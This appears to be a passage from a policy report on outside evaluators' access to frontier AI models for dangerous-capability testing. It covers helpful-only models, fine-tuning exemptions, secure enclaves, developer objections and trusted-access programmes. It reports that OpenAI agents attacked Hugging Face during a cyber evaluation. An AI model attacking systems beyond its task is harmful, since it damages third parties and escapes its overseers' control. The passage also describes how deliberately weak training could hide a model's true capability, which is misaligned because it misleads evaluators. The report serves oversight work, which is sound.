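| Secure facility | Depends on the access allowed inside | Depends on the access | Depends on the access | Depends on the access | Whoever runs the facility |

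**A helpful-only model** is the easiest form of access for a developer to provide, because the developer often has one already. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 in its own tests of whether the model could run an influence operation. The outside evaluator has to trust that the version she receives refuses less but is otherwise as capable as the public model. She can partly check this by comparing the two versions on harmless questions.

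An exemption from screening would let approved evaluators train a model on their own data. The exemption would have to cover both the training data check and the tuned model check, or the company could accept the data and then block the tuned model. This access would give the strongest evidence for an outside judgement, because the evaluators would choose the examples, the settings and the number of attempts.

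A company could vet outside evaluators using some of the criteria in the EU code, which requires them to have expertise in the risk, sound information security and no financial dependence on the developer. Even if the company exempted them from moderation, evaluators would have to trust that it trained the model they asked for, since they never see the weights. OpenAI is also closing its public fine-tuning service, so evaluators of its newest models would need a private version, which OpenAI would have to keep running for a small number of users.

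**Training by the developer** would keep the tuned model on the developer's systems. The evaluator would supply the training file, keep her test questions private, and test the finished model through a restricted connection. Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss shows that a developer can do this kind of training well.

A developer that runs the training itself has a reason to want a low score if it hopes to release the model. It could train for too few steps or choose a poor learning rate, and the result would look like a lack of ability. An evaluator could guard against this by adding a harmless task to the training file that the model does badly at first but should easily learn. If the model's score on that task doesn't improve, the evaluator should distrust the result on the hazardous one. She could also ask for the training log and copies of the model saved at several points during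 training.

**A secure facility** is useful because a company might allow unfiltered fine-tuning there when it wouldn't over the internet. The location alone doesn't help explain a low score, since an evaluator who can only send prompts learns no more there than she would in her own office. The EU code accepts access on a company's premises or on hardware it provides.

Charnock and colleagues describe secure enclaves, software that lets an evaluator use private data with a developer's private model without either party seeing the other's data or model. These tools still need to become more efficient on large computations, and both parties currently have to be online at the same time. For now, a locked-down connection to the developer's own servers looks more practical for training a large model.

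The best choice depends on what the evaluator knows about the low score. If the transcripts are full of refusals, a helpful-only model is the obvious first step and may be enough. If that model still does badly, it needs some form of training. Training by the developer under the evaluator's supervision is probably the easiest form for a cautious company to accept, but an exemption would be better where the public has reason to doubt the company's account.

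### The developers' objections

The most serious objection to more access is that it creates more ways for dangerous material to leak. The training file could leak, and so could an evaluator's notes on how to get past a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that output token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally pass on what she learned at one of them.

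In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) find that the lack of agreed security standards leads developers to restrict access and leaves evaluators without information they need. They sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work is over. The report covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and had support from Google.

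The usual reply is that other industries handle comparable risks. Auditors use temporary accounts that expire automatically, show only what the task requires, and log every file opened. A company could apply the same rules to an evaluator's training file and tuned model. These measures protect both well but do less to stop evaluators from disclosing what they remember, so confidentiality agreements matter too.

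Evaluators could also misuse their access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. A company that already supplies such models has accepted most of this risk, so misuse is a weaker reason not to offer fine-tuning as well. It is a stronger reason if the training file adds expert knowledge that the helpful-only model lacks, because the tuned model would then be more dangerous than anything the evaluator had before.

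Companies have also become more careful about testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. It now encrypts saved copies of its Astra model, restricts who can access them, monitors everything the model does with tools, and keeps staff on call to stop it. A version that an outsider had trained to hack better would presumably need at least as much protection.

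This kind of monitoring could conflict with evaluators' independence, because the EU code says companies shouldn't analyse their test runs without permission. Evaluators could permit monitoring for escapes and attacks but not of their scores or methods. They might also want someone outside the company's product team to read the alerts.

Staff time is the most ordinary objection and the easiest to answer when there are only a few evaluators. Someone has to set up accounts, fix failed jobs and supervise the security measures, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single point of contact for each evaluation, and standard terms so that companies don't have to negotiate every arrangement from scratch.

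A longer test can also delay a release or produce results for a version the company has since changed. Fine-tuning makes such changes harder to handle, because the evaluator may have to repeat the training on the new version before she can compare scores. A company could reduce the problem by letting her develop her training file on an earlier model and reserving the final weeks for one or two runs on the version it intends to release.

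Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public. This risk may explain some reluctance to give access, but it is a poor reason to prevent a test meant to find such behaviour. After a model is released, the EU code limits how long a company can hold back outside evaluators' findings, normally to 30 business days.

### Trusted-access programmes and embedded evaluators

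Several companies now offer their strongest cyber tools only to vetted users. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that some kinds of automated vulnerability research should be available only through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes three similar arrangements: OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and a version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with looser cyber restrictions for approved defenders.

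These programmes show that companies can vet people and give them access the general public doesn't have, which is much of what an exemption from training-data screening would require. But as described, they provide a finished model with looser restrictions, which has the same limits as a helpful-only model. Their main users are defenders who want to fix their own systems and don't need to know the worst a model could do after further training. An evaluator can't assume that joining a programme lets her fine-tune the model unless the terms allow it.

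Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. Even without permission to train a model herself, an embedded evaluator could watch the developer train on an outside evaluator's data, confirm that the developer used the right model and sensible settings, and see the results it chose not to publish. That would remove much of the reason to distrust training by the developer. She would need the right to see the training runs, and the right to request her own runs if she wanted to choose the data and settings.
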